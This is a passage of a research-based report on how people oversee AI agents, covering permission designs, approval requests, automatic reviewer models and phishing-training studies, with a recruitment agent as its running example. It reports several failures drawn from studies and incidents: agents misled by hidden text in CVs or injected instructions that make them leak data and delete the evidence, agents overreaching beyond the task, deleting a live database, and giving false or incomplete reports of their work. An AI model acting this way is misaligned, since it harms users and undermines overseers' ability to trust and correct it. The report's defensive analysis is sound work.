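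Separate agents suit tasks that involve reading strangers' text and then acting on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In recruitment, for example, the reader would open CVs without being able to send or change anything, and the actuator would send invitations without ever seeing a CV.

The protection depends on what the reader passes to the acting agent. If the reader writes a summary in its own words, the hidden paragraph may influence the summary and, through it, the acting agent. Software can prevent this by accepting only fixed answers from the reader, such as a number of years and "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each interview day. The software can also take the email address from the original message, so neither agent has to copy it. Anything unclear, including the volunteer leader, goes to the coordinator.

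CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also keeps strangers' text from determining the agent's actions. It turns the user's request into a small program, and the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. In recruitment, the program would fix the steps, so a CV could supply information for them but not add a new one. The software could also block one applicant's data from going into an email to another. Users can't add this protection alone, and Willison notes that it doesn't help people who combine tools themselves, but buyers can ask whether a product includes it.

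### Harm within the permitted scope

Even if the coordinator gets all of this right, and the agent can only read one folder, add rows and draft invitations, it can still record two years of experience as twelve, leave out a qualified candidate or propose a day when the hiring manager is away. The permissions allow each of these actions. As Sharma and Grossman acknowledge, access control can't ensure that an agent takes the correct action, only that it stays within its permissions.

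The same applies to overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for. The recruitment agent might draft rejections to the other 23 applicants because that seems a natural next step, using the permission it needs for invitations. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on securing coding agents, found that researchers had measured unrequested actions but none of the enforcement methods it covered addressed them. Those methods check whether an action is authorised, and the agent's permission for invitations also covers the rejections.

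Actions that are each permitted can also combine into something nobody would permit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential document and to send outside messages, and does one after the other. Checking each action separately would not catch this. Surapani and colleagues count limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems. Simple limits are still possible. For example, a cap of 20 messages a day would stop an agent from writing to everyone in the mailbox, but not from sending one harmful email.

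*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) is an interview and survey study of how software practitioners decide what to permit an agent to do. The practitioners cared whether an action was allowed, whether it matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The coordinator's settings cover only part of this. They determine whether the agent may add a row to the spreadsheet, but they don't record which candidate the coordinator would have put there.

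## Can the person in charge tell that an agent has gone wrong?

Permission settings won't stop the recruitment agent from misreading a CV or drafting unrequested rejections, so somebody has to notice these mistakes. The coordinator is the obvious person to do this, but has read only one report and 11 invitations.

### What a supervisor can see

Agent products offer up to three views of a run. The final answer is the report the model writes at the end. The list of steps shows the agent's searches, files and messages, sometimes with screenshots. Some products also show written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts.

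Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the hijacking competition, argue that people tend to look only at the final answer, that the lists of an agent's steps are too long and complex to inspect properly, and that leading developers usually hide the raw reasoning. Visible reasoning can help, but it may be a justification that doesn't reflect what led to the action.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested step lists using an experimental agent that works in a web browser. One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The log showed three items being added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but only two were there. Another task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

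The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. A list of steps can't easily show what is missing, such as a source the agent never looked at.

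How much a person can see, stop or undo also depends on how the employer has set up the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, concluded this from 695 publicly reported incidents. Even with the same model and the same task, whether the user has a chance to step in can depend on how much the agent completes between the points where a person is involved.

### Why a good report is weak evidence

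The model writes the final report, not software working from the record of tool calls, so the report can describe work that never happened. It can also describe the 11 invitations accurately and leave out a twelfth email.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as vetting mathematical proofs or checking a payment service before release, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although all the files would have fitted in the model's context and a file counted as read if a single distinctive line reached the model. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In just over half of the incomplete runs, the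 agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in most of the others it did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

A clean report gives the coordinator little evidence that a run went well. Suppose that 5% of runs go wrong, and that all sound runs and 80% of bad ones end with a clean report. Out of 1,000 runs, 950 sound ones and 40 bad ones would produce clean reports. A clean report would therefore lower the chance that the run went wrong only from 5% to about 4%.

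Agents' reports on ordinary work can also be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classified users' accounts of agent failures, found 679 in which the agent had misreported its own actions. One user's agent reported that it had finished work on 15 files, but the user later found that it hadn't updated one of them. This evidence is mostly about programming, where records are unusually good, and nobody has measured how often agents misreport their work in recruitment.

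An accurate report can also come too late. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database in July 2025 and then reported exactly what it had done.

### Do people notice an attack through an agent?

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people recruited online worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or technical jobs. Each did three of nine tasks, in sessions of about 40 minutes, without knowing that the study was about attacks.

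| The participant's task | What the attack made the agent do |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spell "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose the best candidate from CVs | Favour a candidate whose CV contained hidden text |
| Write a medical report | Overstate a patient's depression score |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Misjudge it because of a planted comment |
| Answer a question from the web | Stop searching and invent citations |
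| Get advice on a software package | Recommend a malicious one |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Put health details in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Send personal details to the attacker, then delete the evidence |
| Compare transport prices | Add $10 to a competitor's fare |

The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. By that measure, 8.6% of people noticed when they had seen only a one-time notice about risks at the start, 20% when a reminder appeared beside every response, and 25% when an alert interrupted them because the agent's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% described the attack correctly with the opening notice, and 17.2% did with the alert.

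These rates are less precise than they look, because the paper lists two sets of group sizes, one with about 100 people for each warning and the other with 183, 60 and 60. It also lists 85 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, so the rates are probably shares of tasks rather than people. Either way, most participants missed most attacks.

Alerts helped most where checking was easy. The detection rate rose from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9% to 15% for email and from 8% to 15% for transport prices. People can see a strange spelling on the page, but they have to look up the real fare to spot a wrong one. People who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, and some explained that the warnings made the system feel safe.

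Participants who were confident they could spot problems noticed attacks about as often as those who weren't. Technical professionals noticed them slightly less often than everyone else, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. People rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious of the nine but noticed it only 7% of the time, so knowing the stakes isn't enough.

Over 90% of those who noticed an attack under either of the stronger warnings said at the end of the session that the experience would make them more careful in future. The study didn't test whether anyone later worked differently. An employer would need to know that before using simulated attacks as training.

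### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Agents can also go wrong because a website's design steers them, even without hidden instructions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built test websites with 16 manipulative designs that shoppers often meet, such as pre-ticked consent boxes and false claims that stock is running out.

In the first phase, six agents used the sites alone. They avoided many of the designs, often by taking the first suitable option, but rarely recognised them. Two agents noted in their reasoning that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, and left it ticked.

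In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent on the other eight. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which had done best in the first phase. Participants watched recordings of it and could let them play, pause them or skip the task, so they couldn't correct the agent as they might at work.

| Design | Operator alone | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
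| Pre-ticked boxes | Asked the user | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | Asked the user | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of data | Asked the user | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | Asked the user | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | Asked the user | 40% | 25% |
| Information held back until late | Avoided it | 70% | 100% |
| Bait and switch | Avoided it | 70% | 92% |
| Emotional manipulation | Avoided it | 83% | 100% |
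| Repeated interruptions | Avoided it | 83% | 100% |
| Visual emphasis on one option | Avoided it | 91% | 100% |
| False scarcity | Avoided it | 91% | 100% |
| Misleading claims about other buyers | Avoided it | 100% | 91% |
| Extra steps, too many options, false urgency, shaming | Avoided all four | 100% | 100% |

The percentages show how often people avoided the manipulation. In Tang and colleagues' table, oversight improved results on ten designs, made no difference on four and worsened results on two, although their text says it helped with 14. The simple average rises from 72% to 85% with oversight. Each percentage is based on roughly ten to twelve people, so one person's result changes it by eight to ten points.

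The agent probably accounts for part of that gain. Operator had avoided 11 of the designs on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, where the outcome depended most on the person, people overseeing it avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time. They also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided some designs they hadn't recognised.

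Participants looked at less when they oversaw an agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One participant said the agent had clicked on a product and they "did not even see other ones". Eight said they switched between a panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its actions, and often missed something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also felt less in control, and wanted the agent to leave purchases and matters of taste to them.

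### Why attention fades

Researchers described this problem long before language models. In "Ironies of automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when the automation fails. In a 1995 paper, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris examined the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who rely on more automation understand less of what the system is doing and are less able to step in.

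Two related ideas came out of that period. Loss of vigilance means people watch a reliable system less closely the longer it runs without a fault. Automation bias means people accept a system's output with too little scrutiny. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 paper on the misuse of automation is a standard reference for automation bias, and a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gathered evidence on how often it occurs and what reduces it. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on occasional supervision studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, so it may understate how hard supervision is for office staff who delegate open-ended tasks.

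Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for the same effects with a coding agent. Their 36 participants each did six short programming tasks. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed a visible check, and some had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these uncaught defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

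In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking of their own, but in only 35 did it produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. One program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, so it could pass the supplied example but would fail a test that included a refund. Similarly, the coordinator who opens a straightforward CV and finds the right row learns little about how the agent treated the volunteer leader.

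A visible failure made people more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after such a failure (12 of 24), but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. People understood what they could observe, such as changed files, but were less sure how an agent chose its actions or used their data. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to," and about 63% of those surveyed doubted that agents had always done what they claimed.

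Trust, fatigue and deadlines all reduced scrutiny. About 32% said they watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable, 34% had become less careful about its requests over time, and 42% sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing and only test whether the result worked. But 70% paid more attention when a task was important or risky. These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably understate their lapses. Software practitioners also have better tools for reviewing changes than most office staff, so a coordinator is unlikely to do better.

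### What can a person be asked to notice?

People are best at noticing a problem when something visibly conflicts with what they asked for. When a website in the study by Tang and colleagues slipped an extra item into the basket, 70% of people working alone noticed and removed it. Among the software practitioners, 64% checked a request more carefully if it was unexpected. People can judge such signs without knowing how the agent works, because they are comparing what they see with their own request.

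| Sign | Who can catch it | How |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected recipient | The coordinator | Compare the addresses with the list of candidates |
| Access outside the task | The coordinator, if the product lists it | Look for a folder or app that recruitment doesn't need |
| A skipped step | The coordinator | Compare 34 applications with the number of new rows |
| An action nobody requested | The coordinator | Check the drafts and sent mail for anything extra |
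| A file the agent listed but never read | Software | Match the report against the record of tool calls |
| Data inside a search or web address | Software | Inspect network traffic |
| A message the agent sent and then deleted | Administrators | Keep mail logs that the agent can't change |
| A ranking that hidden text has influenced | Neither, reliably | Search files for hidden text and recheck some candidates by hand |

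No study has tested this list, and people may miss signs they are able to catch. Three in ten people missed the extra item in the basket, on a page they were using themselves. Of the four signs, access outside the task is the one a person is least sure to notice, since it may appear only in a step list that few people read to the end.

The signs in the lower half of the table show up barely or not at all on the coordinator's screen, so asking staff to be more alert to them would achieve little. Software can do some of this checking, and counting opened attachments needs no judgement. Yang and colleagues, who studied the programming reports, also built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the run. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. It would be useless if a product kept no such record or the agent could edit it.

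## Do approval requests stop harmful actions?

Approval requests stop some harmful actions, but many still get through. An approval request comes before the agent acts, so a refusal can prevent the harm. When the coordinator counts the new rows or looks through the sent mail, the agent has already acted. In three experiments from 2026, people refused between 14% and 76% of unwanted or dangerous actions, depending on the task, the people and the information in the request.

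### How products ask

Products use four main designs and often combine them.

| Design | Who decides | In the recruitment task |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The coordinator, each time | 34 requests to add a row and 11 to send an invitation |
| Review by a second model | Another model, which passes doubtful cases to the coordinator | The rows go ahead, and the coordinator sees an email to an unknown address |
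| Standing rules | Software, following choices the coordinator made earlier | Always allow new rows, ask about emails, never delete |
| Approval of a plan | The coordinator, once, before the work starts | One request that lists the steps and the test for inviting someone |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 research papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked people to approve actions while the agent worked, 14 let someone write rules in advance, and 16 let someone limit what the agent could reach. Some of the written rules were only text for the model to read, so they had the same weakness as Yue's instruction to confirm before acting. The survey's example of a product that asks people to approve a whole plan is Devin, a coding agent.

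In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a second model that checks each action of the company's coding agent against the user's request. OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its own coding agent in April. The survey had earlier found no product with such a reviewer, although five papers had proposed one.

Most requests let the user allow or refuse an action, and many let the user make the choice permanent. According to Wang, Li and Tian, each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and only two of the 21 products offered any way to narrow it again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that most of the five commercial agents they examined let users change earlier permissions, so the two surveys probably counted different things. Michael and Roesner also found that these agents tend to offer automated checks as the only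 alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control those checks.

### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three of the designs, leaving out plan approval. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry, so they resemble the coordinator more than the programmers in most such studies do. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

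One group of 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, of 44 people, a model first reviewed the actions. It let eight go ahead and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The remaining 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and software applied their rules. The four kinds were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these kinds and ran automatically.

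People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and people with model review blocked 53.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with their own rules blocked the least, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions go ahead and reported feeling in control.

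The rules blocked little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81.4%) to "ask", which leaves the decision to the person when the action comes up. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, a person approved 133 on the spot, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

That explains why the rules added little protection, but not why people who had set rules did worse than people who had none. When an overreach action came up, those who had set rules were more likely to approve it.

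| Overreach action | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved by people with model review | Approved by people with their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
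| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The study can't show why. The last column leaves out anyone whose rule had already decided the outcome, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set some rules, much as some participants in the study by Li and colleagues felt safer after seeing warnings.

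An action can also overreach without causing harm. Most people in every group approved the call to the airport, which a real traveller might welcome, so some of these approvals are people accepting a useful suggestion. Without the airport call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so people still approved many purchases and intrusions they had never requested.

In the group with model review, the model picked out all seven overreach actions, so seven of the ten requests people saw were for something they had not wanted done. They still approved almost half, which shows that asking about the right actions was not enough to make people refuse them.

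Yan lists several limits. The day was scripted, took participants about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, and put no real money or messages at risk. The groups were small, and the four kinds of action were broad. Fewer people might answer "ask" for a narrower rule, such as "allow emails to people on the candidate list". Yan assigned the first recruits to groups at random but put all the later ones in the group with its own rules, to enlarge it. The later recruits don't explain the result, though, because the gap was slightly larger (25.0 points) among the 94 people from the first wave.

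### What the request shows

Sometimes nobody can tell from an approval request that the action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows where the contents came from can see that the email breaks the instruction.

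Eighty volunteers each had to allow or refuse 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. Each person used one of four versions of the request, with 20 people per version.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
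| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the log version, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version of the approval request to the last, mostly because of added information. The last two versions contain the same facts, but one states the combined effect in a sentence ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") and the other leaves people to piece it together from a log. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the one-sentence version, but the comparison was inconclusive because the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the problem depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each version.

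The extra information also made people refuse more legitimate actions, which matters because unsafe requests are much rarer at work than in the experiment. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study, moving from the shortest version to the fullest would stop about 1.5 more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests. It would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and take nearly five more hours to review. That is worthwhile if the unsafe actions are emails that expose applicants' medical details, but not if they are misplaced spreadsheet rows.

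In practice, people would probably also read requests less carefully than participants did in the study, where half of the requests were unsafe. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row has much less reason to read the next one carefully.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or could have. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the software to approve actions automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it. It typically showed a command, and a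 routine-looking command to install a program doesn't show what the program will do to other files.

The reports can't show how well approval works overall, because people seldom publish accounts of mistakes they prevented. They do show that a product with approval requests can offer little protection if its users have switched them off.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of approval requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same article reported that 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests off.

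Most requests deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of requests. People's own accounts are better evidence. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of software practitioners said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

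The most direct evidence is a trial that Anthropic ran through a research company. The company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the trial to justify replacing these requests. But the decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and even the early refusal rate was low.

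Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. A person can check a plan against what they wanted, but may not understand a single command. Users probably rejected many of the plans because they preferred another approach, not because of safety concerns. A plan also can't settle everything in advance. The volunteer leader's case, for example, would still require judgement.

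### Why products moved to automatic review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) explains why OpenAI lets a second model answer approval requests in its coding agent, Codex. Frequent requests led users to switch off all restrictions, write rules so broad that they allowed almost anything, or approve actions they didn't understand. Requests also meant that users couldn't leave long tasks unattended.

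The reviewer is a separate model that receives the proposed action with the user's aims, information about the agent's environment and a security policy. It reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. In four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in three it stops and asks the user. Without the reviewer, the user would have received all 720 approval requests.

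Anthropic's reviewer looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval. In August 2026 the reviewer began to replace manual approval as the coding agent's default. Some actions skip the reviewer, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

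### How well automatic review works

In the trial with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands the reviewer let through. Having a person check every command alongside the reviewer would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Other tests give similar figures, although the developers ran or commissioned them. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by transferring data nobody had meant to share. It refused 99.3% of invented prompt injection cases that involved running hostile code or sending data out. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to find the weak points of Anthropic's reviewer. The share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.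 Anthropic warns against reading that 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were harsher than anything its agent would do unprompted.

In a third test, Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running with the reviewer, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there were very few successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. OpenAI's reviewer made a clear difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded when the reviewer was on. Both companies have since released newer models.

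Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where a person approved each action, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

All of this concerns programming, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous. But an invitation to the wrong candidate looks like any other invitation. Wang, Li and Tian argue that a model can't fully replace a person as reviewer, however capable it becomes, because some of what the person wants isn't in the request. No reviewer can tell whether the coordinator counts volunteering as supervisory experience if the coordinator has never said. Wang, Li and Tian also point out that text that misleads the agent might mislead the reviewer too, since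 both are language models.

The evidence suggests giving the model reviewer and the person different jobs. In Yan's experiment, a model identified every action that went beyond the task, but it also flagged three required ones. The model couldn't know whether people wanted the extra actions, so they had to decide that themselves. Neither can guarantee that an action won't happen, so the coordinator still needs to limit the agent's access. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer doesn't guarantee security, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

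### What makes a request worth answering

For the recruitment agent, a request the coordinator could answer sensibly might differ from a typical one as follows.

| Feature | Typical request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Allow the agent to use email?" | "Invite this candidate to an interview on Tuesday at 10:00" |
| Recipient | "Send to candidate" | The full address, with a note on whether it matches the application |
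| Contents | The name of an attachment | The name, and which files the agent used to make it |
| Reversibility | Not mentioned | "You can't recall this message once it has gone" |
| Refusal | "Cancel" | "Skip this candidate", "Edit the message" or "Stop all invitations" |

The details in an approval request need to come from the software that will carry out the action, because the agent's own description may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend this, and they also recommend that the request quote the user's original instruction and let the person approving it open the evidence behind each statement. Otherwise, a confident but mistaken summary could mislead people more than a vague one. The researchers have not tested whether people catch such mistakes.

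The coordinator's agent should also ask for approval rarely, and reversibility is as good a guide to which actions need approval as it is to permissions. Where the software can hold changes back, the user can review them together at the end instead of in many small requests. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still awaiting the user's decision. Leaving the 11 invitations as drafts works in much the same way.

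Holding back an agent's changes doesn't help with actions that take effect at once, such as reading a confidential file or sending its contents to a website. Those actions need either an approval request beforehand or a limit that blocks them.

Sending fewer requests will not be enough if people approve the ones they get, as the people with model review did in Yan's experiment. Yan suggests that software could turn repeated answers into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones, and have the user confirm each rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness more than preference. If someone has clicked "allow" 40 times without reading, a rule based on those clicks would keep approving actions they never checked, so the confirmation would have to show what the new rule allows.

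Refusing has to be easy and clear. If the only alternative to "send" is to cancel the whole run, a coordinator with a deadline has a strong reason to press "send". The study of software practitioners recommends letting people refuse a single action or rule out a whole approach. OpenAI reports that its agent finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. That helps if the coordinator objected to the wording of an email, but not if the coordinator didn't want the candidate contacted at all and the agent sends a calendar invitation instead. An unanswered request should count as a refusal, so that an invitation drafted at the weekend stays unsent until someone approves it.

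## Does security training change what people do?

People approve many agent actions that they have good reason to refuse, and there is little direct evidence on whether training changes that. Li and colleagues asked people who had noticed a staged attack whether they would be more careful in future. Most said yes, but nobody checked whether they were. Phishing training is the best available comparison, because researchers have followed thousands of employees for months and recorded what they clicked. Their results suggest that the usual training changes behaviour only a little.

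### Four phishing studies

Most of this research concerns embedded training, in which anyone who falls for a simulated phishing email lands on a page explaining the mistake.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months. Each received eight imitation phishing emails. The company randomly chose half of them to see a training page, which they could read or close, whenever they did something dangerous such as typing in a password. The other half saw no training. The training group did something dangerous 2,730 times (about 4.6% of emails) and the untrained group 2,155 times (about 3.7%).

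The researchers had not expected training to do harm. Their best clue to the cause came from a questionnaire that 151 people completed. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack, but that explanation is tentative because so few people answered.

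In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three imitation phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some people who failed saw a training page at once. Others got an email the next morning, either asking them to do the training or warning that a second failure would make it compulsory. The table shows how often people who had failed at least once failed again.

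| After the first failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Request to train, next morning | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email only, next morning | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning contained no lesson about phishing, yet it worked about as well as the training page. In interviews, almost everyone said they had not gone through the page's content, usually because they had no time or already knew they had failed a test. The researchers concluded that the effect came from the reminder. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice did no better than none, and a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email did not increase reports. The groups were small, though, so the fall from 7.9% to 0.7% is a difference between ten people and one. The warning also carried a threat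 and went to the employee's manager, so the study can't show how well a friendly reminder would work.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the four studies, covering more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked a simulated phishing link. Trained staff failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

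The kind of training seemed to matter for the few who finished it. People who completed an interactive session, with questions to answer, were 19% less likely to fail later than those who left one unfinished. More careful people may be more likely to finish their training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who closed it.

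The most encouraging result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group for 12 months. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, which the paper describes as a 52% reduction.

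### Why the results conflict

The first three studies compared trained staff with untrained staff over the same period. Tóth and colleagues compared the same workforce before and after training and don't describe an untrained group, so something else that changed during the year could have lowered the failure rate.

The mix of emails varied from month to month. Tóth and colleagues used 31 templates, and the share of recipients who fell for each one ranged from 0% to 36%. At UC San Diego Health, an email about vacation policy caught 30.8% of recipients and one about an Outlook password caught 1.8%. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in June would see its failure rate fall by 94% even if it trained nobody.

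Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, and they credit the immediate feedback. But in the 2021 study by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked on one imitation email never clicked on another, and half of the participants had no training. Most people who make a rare mistake don't repeat it within the year, whether or not their employer trains them.

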